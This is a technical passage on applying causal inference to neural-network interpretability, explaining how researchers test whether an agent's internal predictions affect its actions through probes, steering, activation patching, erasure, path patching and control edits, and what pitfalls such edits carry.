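Resampling tests only predictions that the agent would make anyway. If a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of a staircase forecasts a fall in 999 samples out of 1,000, a researcher needs about 1,000 samples to observe one case in which it forecasts no fall and see what it does. As Kivva and colleagues note, a dataset that is too small can lack a combination that is possible in principle. The advantage of resampling is that the network really produced every prediction in the comparison, which is not true of every edit made by hand.

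### The front-door formula

The logs may not contain the observation at all, for instance because a company deletes its camera footage. The back-door formula is then unusable. Pearl's *front-door formula* does without the observation if the logs include a mediator M, a variable through which the prediction affects the action:

P(a | do(p)) = Σₘ P(m | p) Σₚ′ P(a | p′, m) P(p′)

Pearl's example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer. An unmeasured gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. The front-door formula first calculates the effect of smoking on tar, which the gene doesn't confound. It then calculates the effect of tar on cancer, using the back-door formula to adjust for smoking. In the front-door formula, p′ ranges over all the values of P in the logs, regardless of the value p that the intervention would set.

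The formula needs three conditions, which for an agent are:

- The prediction affects the action only through M.
- The observation affects M only through the prediction.
- Nothing else affects both M and the action, unless conditioning on the prediction closes that path too.

An activation between a network's forecast and its motor command will rarely meet the front-door conditions, because in many networks the later layers also receive information about the image that bypasses the forecast. Positivity is also a problem, because estimating P(a | p′, m) requires episodes in which the same prediction occurred with different values of M. If M is a function of P, each prediction occurs with only one value of M. In a deterministic network, therefore, the front-door formula usually fails for the same reason as the back-door formula.

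### Closed models, logs and shifted predictions

Many companies let customers use a model without giving them its weights, so outsiders can change the input but not the activations. Pearl describes a similar situation in medicine, where researchers who can't set people's cholesterol directly might assign them diets instead. This reveals the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and nothing confounds cholesterol with heart disease. The corresponding experiment on a closed agent is to change its forecast by changing the prompt. This tests the forecast's effect on the action only if the prompt has no other way to affect the action, and in most agents the prompt probably has many other ways.

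Changing the input can still answer other questions. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe auditors who suspect that an automated system for speeding tickets penalises certain car colours. The auditors change the car's colour in the video without changing its speed. If the decision changes, the colour caused the change, although the experiment doesn't show which internal state transmitted the effect.

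An analyst who has only logs of past behaviour, by contrast, can't change anything. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) give the example of a system that learns to drive from recordings of other drivers. The drivers reacted to the tail light of the car in front, but the recordings contain only positions and velocities, so the light is an unobserved confounder. Schulte and Poupart show that if the analyst conditions on all the direct causes of a variable, observing its value is equivalent to setting it.

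The direct causes of a prediction inside a network are the activations that feed into it. Logging and adjusting for all of them would remove the confounding, but in a deterministic network it would also leave no variation in the prediction to learn from. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which adjusting for more variables may control confounding better but can make positivity harder to satisfy.

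An incomplete log can make differences in an agent's predictions look like the result of random sampling when they are not. If engineers store only a blurred copy of each camera image, the log will contain different predictions for identical stored images. These differences come from details that the blurring removed, and those details may also affect the action directly. Before treating the variation as a natural experiment, the analyst needs to know that it came from sampling noise.

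The calculus also covers changes that shift the distribution of a prediction without fixing its value. For example, an engineer may want to know how a robot would behave if its forecasts became less reliable. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) handles such changes by averaging over the new distribution, P*(p | o):

Σₒ Σₚ P(a | do(p), o) P*(p | o) P(o)

In the O, P, A graph, rule 2 again replaces do(p) with p, so logs can be enough to estimate the effect of setting P. The mixed agent avoids the trap in 78% of episodes when its forecasts are right 80% of the time. The formula predicts that this would drop to 66% if forecast accuracy fell to 60%. A researcher with the weights could check this prediction by sampling forecasts at the lower accuracy and writing them into the network.

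Shifts like this need a weaker form of positivity, because the logs need only contain the pairs of prediction and observation that the new distribution would produce. An analyst might be able to study slightly more pessimistic forecasts but not extreme ones. The weaker requirement doesn't help in the deterministic case. *Positivity* (2022) reviews several alternatives to the average effect and concludes that they are all informative only if positivity holds in at least some cases.

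### Unrolling loops into steps

The three rules assume a graph without cycles, but some agents contain loops. Examples include recurrent networks and some robot policies in which video and action influence each other as the network generates them. A single graph of such a policy would have arrows from P to A and from A to P.

The cycle disappears if each variable has a separate copy for every step of the computation. P₁ and A₁ influence P₂ and A₂, which influence P₃ and A₃. All the arrows point forward in time, so no path leads back to where it started. This works for recurrent steps and for rounds of refinement in which a policy computes a new video and a new action from the previous ones.

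After unrolling, the researcher has to choose which copy to edit. The intervention do(P₂ = p) changes the prediction only at step 2, and the network may restore the original prediction when it computes P₃. Setting P₁, P₂ and P₃ all to p is a different experiment and can give a different result.

An analyst working from logs also has more to adjust for. The state that a recurrent network carries over from the first step can affect both P₂ and A₂, so it is a confounder, like the current observation. When video and action are generated together, noise that starts in one can spread to the other, so the final video and action may vary together across samples even if the action never depends on the video.

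Over an episode, actions also change what the agent sees next, which adds the path A₁ → O₂ → P₂. If an action and a later prediction are correlated in the logs, the action may have caused the prediction. Pearl notes that an action can remove the condition that made it possible, as when a robot opens a closed door, and that representing this requires a graph indexed by time.

*Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) restates the three rules of the do-calculus for graphs with cycles. This is useful for systems whose steps nobody can observe separately, though Pearl warns that the analyst must also check that the remaining equations are stable after the intervention. If a network runs for a fixed number of steps, its code gives the order of every computation, so a researcher can unroll the loop exactly into a graph without cycles.

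## How is a prediction found inside a network and changed?

To test whether a prediction affects an action, a researcher names a candidate prediction, trains a probe to read it, and compares that probe with one trained on the raw input. The researcher then chooses a place in the network to edit, makes the edit, and measures how the action changes. Depending on the edit, the result can show that the prediction is enough to change the action or that the agent needs the prediction.

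### Finding the prediction

The candidate must be specific enough to check against what later happens. For the Sokoban agent, one candidate was the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The correct answer for a large share of squares was "never", so a probe could have scored well by always giving that answer. They therefore used the *macro F1 score*, which is the average of the probe's separate scores on the five answers (the four directions and "never"), so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

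A robot's next camera image looks much like the current one, so a probe can predict most of it even if the network makes no forecast. In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore probed for the change between the two images. They probed Fast-WAM, the robot policy that trains on video prediction but generates no video when it acts, and an otherwise identical policy trained only to act. They used the difference in probe accuracy to measure how much information video prediction had added.

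Part of what changes in the image is the robot's own arm. Erasing the forecast could therefore also erase information about the arm's position or its planned movement, and the action might change for that reason alone. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the change in the image, Δz, from the demonstrated action a and the robot's state s. They erased only what was left over:

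r = Δz − W[a; s]

A comparison task can also show whether a probe's success is specific to the task being studied. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on language models completing rhyming couplets, to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the end of the first. On ordinary text, the same kind of probe did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequencies, so its success on couplets did not come from a general ability to predict distant words.

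Researchers can use probes to help decide where to edit. In the Sokoban agent, probes that read a 3 × 3 patch of squares did little better than probes that read a single square. This indicates that the agent stores its forecast for a square in the 32 numbers for that square. Bush and colleagues edited those numbers.

The prediction also has to be edited at a point that feeds into the action. In Fast-WAM, the part of the network that generates actions reads visual features from the part trained on video. Wang and colleagues edited only the copies of these features that the action part reads, so any change in the action had to come through that connection.

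### Adding, copying and removing a prediction

Steering changes the activation for one square of the Sokoban board to

g′ = g + w

where g is the original activation and w is the set of weights that the probe uses for one answer, such as "left". The probe scores that answer by multiplying g by w, so adding w always raises the score. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" vector on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

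A steering vector can be made without a probe. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, averaged the activations over 85 opening lines that end in one rhyme and subtracted the average over 85 lines that end in another. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token. Successful steering shows that pushing the network in that direction is enough to change the action, but not that the agent relied on the prediction before the push.

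*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one that the same network computed on another input:

h(x) ← h(x′)

Ma and Rui used pairs of opening lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activation at one token and layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". This patching has an advantage over steering because the network itself computed the inserted activation, but it copies everything that differs between the two inputs at that token and layer. For example, if a box falls in one scene but not in another, it may also stand in a different position in each, and the patch would copy the position along with the forecast.

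*Erasure* removes the directions that carry the prediction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged:

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

The columns of U are those directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, and μ is the average activation. The formula resets h to its average along each direction in U. To find the directions, Wang and colleagues trained a probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left. The forecast took up between 128 and 192 of the 3,072 dimensions. If the action changes after erasure, the agent was using something in those directions.

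Researchers can also replace a whole activation with zero, its average or a value from a randomly chosen input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) lists all three. The two-door example shows how they differ. The mixed agent goes left with probability 0.1 + 0.6P + 0.2O, which is 0.9 when the trap is on the right.

- Replacing P with zero lowers that probability to 0.3. But zero is a forecast too, since P = 0 means that the trap is on the left. When the trap really is on the left, the edit changes nothing.
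- Replacing P with its average, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.6. The agent never computes this value itself, and another agent might react to it strangely. If an agent went left whenever P was above 0.4, it would treat the average as a firm forecast of a trap on the right.
- Replacing P with its value from a random episode gives 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half, which also averages 0.6. Every inserted value is one that the agent really produces.

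In robot policies that generate a future before acting, researchers can also corrupt the generated future itself. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*. They mixed the future frames with noise at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, while preserving each channel's mean and variance so that the network wouldn't receive unusually large or small numbers. They also swapped the order of the two future frames during the last 25%, 50% or 100% of the steps in which the policy turns noise into video and action. Both edits left the current frame unchanged. The noise corrupts what the future frames contain without changing their order, whereas the swap changes only the order. Comparing the two edits showed that these policies' actions depended mainly on the order of the frames.

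### Total, direct and indirect effects

The prediction in the two-door example is a mediator, because the trap's position affects the action partly through it. Suppose the trap moves from the left door to the right. Let A(o, p) be the probability that the agent goes left when the observation is o and the prediction is p. For the mixed agent, three effects follow:

Total effect = A(1, 1) − A(0, 0) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

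Natural direct effect = A(1, 0) − A(0, 0) = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Natural indirect effect = A(0, 1) − A(0, 0) = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The *total effect* is measured by letting everything change. The *natural direct effect* is measured by changing the observation but holding the prediction at the value it had before the trap moved. The *natural indirect effect* is measured by keeping the observation fixed and giving the prediction the value it would have had if the trap had moved.

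The word "natural" means that the mediator takes a value it would have had anyway, rather than one the experimenter chose. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and holding aspirin at zero makes the drug useless. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the drug has an effect, which Pearl calls a *controlled* direct effect. Measuring natural effects requires testing the same case twice, which is rarely possible with people but easy with a network.

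Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". The ratio was about 0.14, and it rose to about 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, they wrote "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". They did the same with *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. In the small version of GPT-2, editing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as editing all of them.

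Activation patching estimates a natural indirect effect, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. Changing the input while restoring the old activation estimates the natural direct effect. Steering and erasure estimate neither, because the researcher chooses the new value instead of taking it from another input. If they succeed in setting the prediction, they estimate the effect of giving it a chosen value, which is comparable to an average treatment effect.

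### Enough to change the action, or needed for it?

The mixed agent's direct and indirect effects add up to its total effect because its rule only adds the two influences. Vig and colleagues found that the effects roughly added up in their language models too, which surprised them because the models are not linear. In other agents, the sum can be far from the total effect. The *both-signals agent* goes left with probability 0.9 if both the observation and the prediction put the trap on the right, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The *either-signal agent* goes left with probability 0.9 if at least one of them puts the trap on the right, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Both agents' logs look the same as the mixed agent's.

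| Agent | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Change when P is set to 0 with the trap on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Both-signals | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Either-signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The indirect effect measures whether inserting a forecast of a trap on the right, when the trap is on the left, is enough to change the action. The last column measures whether the agent needs that forecast, by removing it when the trap is on the right. The both-signals agent needs the forecast, but the forecast alone is not enough to change its action. The either-signal agent changes its action when the forecast is inserted, but does not need it. A researcher who only inserted forecasts would conclude that the both-signals agent ignores them, even though it needs one to reliably avoid a trap on the right.

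The average treatment effect is 0.4 for both of these agents, so it doesn't distinguish them either. To learn how an agent uses a prediction, researchers have to insert it where it was absent, remove it where it was present, and report the two results separately.

### Path patching

A prediction can affect an action by several routes. For example, a robot's prediction that a cup will fall might affect its motor command directly and also change which part of the image later layers attend to. Patching the prediction changes both routes at once, whereas *path patching* changes one at a time.

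Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Information can pass through both layers, through either one or through neither, which makes four routes. Path patching gives each route its own copy of the input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are the same, G is the original network. If the researcher changes only x₃, the new information travels only along the path that passes through both layers in turn.

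In practice, researchers usually get the same result by saving and reinserting activations. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced path patching, changes one attention head while freezing the other heads at their original values, saves what a later component would then receive, and inserts only that into a fresh run. Ma and Rui used a two-stage version. They first ran the original couplet with only the rhyme word's activation replaced, and saved the outputs of a few attention heads at the end of the line. They then ran the original couplet again, inserting only those outputs. Any change in the rhyme had to travel from the rhyme word through those heads.

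Path patching can also measure how much of a behaviour a proposed set of routes accounts for. The researcher leaves the original input on those routes, puts a different input on all the others, and measures how far the output moves. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

Suppose someone claims that the mixed agent's choice depends only on the route through its prediction. Changing the observation on the direct route moves the probability of going left by 0.2, out of a total effect of 0.8, so the claim explains 75% of the behaviour.

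Real explanations can score much lower. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known account of how a small language model continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The model used the routes in this account, but they explained only 28% of the behaviour. Adding other routes raised this to 49%.

### Control edits

An edit can change an action just by disturbing the network, so researchers compare each edit with others that disturb the network about as much.

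The usual control for steering is a random vector of the same length. Bush and colleagues took theirs from randomly initialised probes and scaled them to match the vectors from trained probes. On some levels, these random vectors put the agent on the intended route in about 30% of trials, so success rates there must be compared with 30% rather than zero.

Removing the same number of random directions is too weak a control for erasure. If a researcher picks 128 random directions out of 3,072, they contain only about 4% of the variation in the activations on average, so removing them would hardly disturb the network. Wang and colleagues therefore drew their random directions in proportion to how much the activations vary along them.

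As controls for patching, Ma and Rui inserted either an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather or zeros. The models then switched to the target rhyme very rarely, if ever, so the effect depended on which word the activation came from.

A policy that samples its actions also provides a natural unit of measurement. Wang and colleagues generated an action with the edit and two without it, using different random noise for the two unedited actions. They then calculated

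δ = (typical difference between edited and unedited action) / (typical difference between the two unedited actions)

A δ of 1 means the edit moved the action as much as a new random draw would have. This value still has to be compared with the δ of a control edit, because other edits may also move the action. In Fast-WAM's last four layers, erasing the forecast gave a δ of 1.06, but erasing random directions gave 0.90.

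It also helps to test an edit at several strengths, because an effect that appears at low strength and grows steadily is easier to attribute to the prediction than one that appears only when the edit is very large. With a multiplier of 1, a steering vector made from the difference between two averages moves the average activation for one rhyme exactly to the average for the other. Maar and colleagues chose 1.5 because values slightly above 1 worked more consistently, although this moves the activation past the target average.

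### Independent cases and the choice of layer

The number of trials can make a result look more certain than it is. Bush and colleagues tested each type of intervention on 200 levels, but they made these by rotating and reflecting 25 designs to give eight versions of each. If the agent's outcome is always the same on all eight versions of a design, the experiment has only 25 independent cases. A success rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 200 independent levels. The true margin probably lies between the two. The standard deviations that Bush and colleagues report measure variation between five separately trained probes, not the uncertainty from having only 25 designs.

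Ma and Rui drew 20 completions from each of five pairs of opening lines and treated the pair as the independent unit. They used a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole pairs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result. For a success rate of 63%, this gave a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. Treating all 100 completions as independent would have given roughly 54% to 72%. Even the wider interval is rough, because five pairs can form only 126 different samples.

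Wang and colleagues trained and tested their probes on 800 short windows from 100 robot episodes. Windows from the same episode show the same objects in nearly the same positions, so a probe trained on some of them could do well on the others by recognising the scene. To prevent this, the researchers put all the windows from each episode in either the training data or the test data. They tested the erasures on a separate set of episodes.

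Choosing the best layer can also inflate the estimated effect. Suppose a researcher tests 60 layers, none of which has any effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the estimates are independent, the largest will be about 12 points on average. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

Maar and colleagues chose the layer and token where steering had the largest intended effect, separately for each model and pair of rhymes. This is a sensible way to find where a plan is stored. A researcher should then measure the size of the effect again on lines not used in the choice. Random edits should go through the same selection, because the best of 60 random edits will also look better than a typical one.

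### When does an edit count as setting the prediction?

Controls can show that the content of an edit matters, but the edited numbers may still represent something other than the prediction. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), Geiger and colleagues were the first to use it to interpret AI models.

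The researcher starts with a simple model, such as O → P → A, and a translation from the network's activations to the values of O, P and A. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every edit under consideration,

translate(network after the edit) = simple model after do(P = p)

where p is the value that the edited activations translate to. Editing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then setting P. If this holds, the edit counts as setting the prediction.

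Researchers test the condition with *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches with a predicted result. They take two inputs, a base and a source. In the simple model, they set P to its value for the source and work out what the agent should do on the base. In the network, they copy the corresponding activations from the source run into the base run and see what the agent does. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the predicted and actual actions match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely the simple model fits the network.

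This accuracy needs a baseline. Suppose the simple model is that a two-door agent goes left whenever P = 1, and the researcher records only the door the agent is more likely to choose. The observation-only agent ignores P, but the model's accuracy for it is still 50%, because in half of the pairs the trap is behind the same door in both inputs and the swap changes nothing. If the researcher counts only pairs in which the model predicts a change, the accuracy falls to 0%.

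The mixed agent would score 100% on either count, even though its observation also has a direct effect on its action. Comparing probabilities would reveal this effect. When the trap is on the left and the agent receives a forecast of a trap on the right, it goes left with probability 0.7, whereas a model based on P alone predicts 0.9. The simple model therefore also needs an arrow from O to A.

A prediction rarely has its own dedicated neuron, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines *distributed* interchange interventions. These convert the activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates and convert back. The researcher can search for coordinates that give high accuracy, but should then test them on new pairs of inputs, for the same reason as with the choice of layer.

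The theory also helps test the assumption that a treatment comes in only one version. If the assumption holds, edits that translate to the same value of P should all have the same effect on the action. Suppose a patch from another scene and a steering vector both translate to "the cup will fall", but the patch makes a robot reach for the cup and the steering vector makes it freeze. Then the translation has left out something that matters, and at least one of the edits changed something besides the forecast.

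## How can an edit change the action when the network never used the prediction?

An edit can change an agent's action even if the agent never uses the edited prediction on ordinary inputs. The edit may push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, or join the prediction to an unrelated part of the network that controls the action. It may also change something besides the prediction. And a very flexible search method can find an edit that works in almost any network, trained or untrained.

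### Activations the network would never produce

An *off-distribution activation* is one that the network would not compute on any ordinary input. Researchers can easily create one by accident when an edit combines values that are ordinary separately but never occur together. In the same way, a clerk who copies a tall man's height into a small child's medical record could create a record of someone who is 1.90 m tall and weighs 15 kg.

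Patching part of an activation can have the same result, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common editing methods on real networks, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differed among themselves.

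The unusual part of an edited activation is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies it by zero, the network behaves as if it were not there. But the edit can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. The network answers "A" if the units sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. There are two ordinary inputs of each class. The edit adds the average difference between A and B activations, as many steering vectors do.

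| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A", but in case 1 the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. A researcher who saw only the answers would think the edit had made the network represent A in its usual way. Comparing the edit with a random vector of the same length might not reveal the problem, because the random vector may never activate unit 3.

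A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the activity in unit 3 makes the network switch to a third answer, "C", when a context signal reaches a level that could not produce "C" without the edit. Tests in one context can therefore miss side effects that appear in another, and nobody can test every context.

An edit may change the action only because it is much larger than the changes that normally occur in the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied a vector that makes the language model Qwen put present-tense verbs into the past, and another that makes Llama translate English into Spanish. It compared each vector with the natural change in activation between a prompt with shuffled examples and one with correct examples. At the strengths that worked,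 the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had little effect. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the results do not show how common such oversized vectors are.

Edits can be unusual in content as well as in size. For example, when Tang and colleagues swapped the order of future video frames inside robot policies, they may have given the policies a sequence unlike anything in training.

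One remedy is to move the edited activation back towards ordinary ones. In the three-unit example, Grant and colleagues project it onto the line between the two natural A activations. Unit 3 then becomes inactive and the answer returns to "B", which they take to confirm that the hidden pathway caused the change. But the network never produces the projected activation either. It is the midpoint of the two natural A activations, and its sum is 0, although both of theirs are above 0. Projection can therefore also hide an effect that a real A activation would have had.

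Another remedy is to penalise unusual activations while searching for the edit. Grant and colleagues average natural activations that have the values the edited activation should represent, then penalise edits far from this average. In a small synthetic network, the penalty cut the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99% of the edits still had the intended effect. They warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

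Researchers can also steer along a curve instead of a straight line. If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through activations that the network never produces. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), straight-line steering moved a language model's predictions well away from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also steers along the surface where the activations lie.

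### A direction that joins two unrelated parts

An edit can also create a connection between a prediction and an action. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has an activation with two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is 1 when the robot predicts a fall and −1 when it doesn't, but its output weight is 0, so it has no effect on the motors. Coordinate 2 is always 0, but its output weight is 1, so raising it would make the robot turn.

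A researcher takes the activation (1, 0) from a run with a forecast fall and patches it into (−1, 0) from a run without one. Instead of copying the whole activation, the researcher copies only its position along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

patched = base + [(source − base) · v] v

The difference between source and base is (2, 0), and its length along v is √2. Multiplying √2 by v gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is

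(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The diagonal edit raises the output from 0 to 1 and makes the robot turn, even though the network doesn't use the forecast. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0), whose output is still 0, and patching either coordinate alone also leaves the output at 0. The diagonal edit works because it takes the difference in coordinate 1 and writes part of it into coordinate 2.

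Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and call it an *interpretability illusion*. Researchers are unlikely to choose such a diagonal by hand, but they often use *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The search accepts any direction with that effect, including a diagonal like this one.

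Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model represents which name came first, and the researchers searched the eighth layer's *MLP* for a direction that carries this information. This MLP is a block of 3,072 neurons whose values the model compresses into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the block's dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later, so many directions in it could be like coordinate 1.

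For comparison, they also searched the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The scores below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference, in logits, for the correct name. A score of 100% means the patch removed the preference on average.

| Patch | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
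| Along the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the search can succeed without anything the MLP had learned. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) adds that such a direction can pass the usual tests for sufficiency and necessity.

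Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the label "illusion". The MLP patch changed the model's answer to the intended name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, its logit advantage would halve but the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely changes an answer, but that three components with effects this large would together change it.

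The two teams also disagree about a second experiment, in which a patch makes a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that the search used a single pair of facts, so the direction it found may simply produce the other fact's answer and would probably fail on any new pair. This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, because its final test used different names, places and sentence patterns.

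Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it can reject a direction that the network uses. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that computes h = (x, 0, x) from its input x and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Everyone agrees that the signal travels through h₃. Patching h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the part of the h₃ direction that cannot affect the output, patching along what remains raises the output only to 1.8.

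That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output to 5 again. But the same procedure gives 5 for the illusory direction in this network, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions here. The test is more convincing in GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP leads to the same conclusion.

Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how the network spreads information over its neurons, not as illusions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction and the real one swap roles. In GPT-2, though, a similar rotation would have to mix separate components. We can learn whether a forecast affects actions in normal operation without settling whether the direction is illusory. The vacuum cleaner's diagonal shows that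 the robot could turn if something raised coordinate 2, but no forecast ever raises it.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second direction does not have to be dormant. In its example, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also represents whether the subject is a man or a woman, but this does not affect the verb. A direction that combines number and gender can make it seem that the model uses "is" for a man and "are" for a woman.

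Sutter and colleagues found combinations of this kind, which they call *parasite features*, in trained models on a grammatical agreement task and a two-digit addition task. In an agent, a direction that tracks a forecast could combine in the same way with a direction the agent always uses to choose its actions.

### Changing more than the prediction

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people type faster with warm hands, and warms their hands by giving them mugs of coffee to drink. If they type faster, the caffeine may be the reason. Philosophers of science call an intervention like this *fat-handed*, because it changes both its target and something else that affects the outcome.

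The philosopher James Woodward gives four conditions for an intervention in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Applied to an edit of an agent's prediction, they are:

- The edit changes the prediction.
- While the edit is in place, it alone determines the prediction, and the observation no longer does.
- The edit affects the action only through the prediction.
- The edit is statistically independent of anything else that affects the action by a route that bypasses the prediction.

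Steering usually fails to meet the condition that the edit alone determines the prediction, because adding a vector shifts the prediction from whatever it was before. Asiaee distinguishes *hard* interventions, which fix a value, from *soft* ones, which change how the network computes it. Adding a vector is a soft intervention. It can still provide evidence of an effect, but the researcher cannot assume that every run received the same prediction.

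Independence requires that the choice of edit not depend on anything else that could affect the action, such as what the camera shows. If a researcher inserts a forecast of a fall only into runs where the camera shows a staircase, the robot may turn because of the staircase rather than the forecast. Testing both values of the forecast on every saved image separates the two effects.

Fat-handed edits violate the condition that the edit affects the action only through the prediction. The observation-only agent from the two-door example never uses its forecast P. Suppose its network first turns the observation into an internal command C, where C = 1 means "go left", and then acts on C.

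A researcher makes a steering vector from the average difference between episodes with the trap on the right and episodes with it on the left. Both P and C differ between these episodes, so the vector contains both. Adding it to a run with the trap on the left sets both P and C to 1. The probability of going left rises from 0.1 to 0.9, just as it would in the prediction-only agent. The edit would also pass a random-vector control, because a random vector would not have this effect.

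The risk is greatest for forecasts of the agent's own behaviour. Adding a vector for "will go left" may directly trigger the command to go left, and then the action changes whether or not the agent uses the forecast. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally that a steering vector may activate an unintended feature correlated with the target.

Shih and colleagues developed a test of whether an edit gives the network a state to compute with or only an answer. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed this bit inside the network without changing the written text. If the model uses the edited state, it should apply the next move to it and arrive at a predictable new state.

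The edit had this effect in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. The researchers then kept the edited state but changed the next move, and the model's answer changed to match. This would not happen if the edit had written a fixed answer.

They also copied the state from another run in which a different move came next, so the copied activation might have carried that run's answer. In the first version of the task, the model followed its own next move in 80% of cases and gave the other run's answer in 20%. The controls gave similar results in a second family of models. However, these models had learned in training to write and update an explicit state, and an ordinary agent may have no state this explicit.

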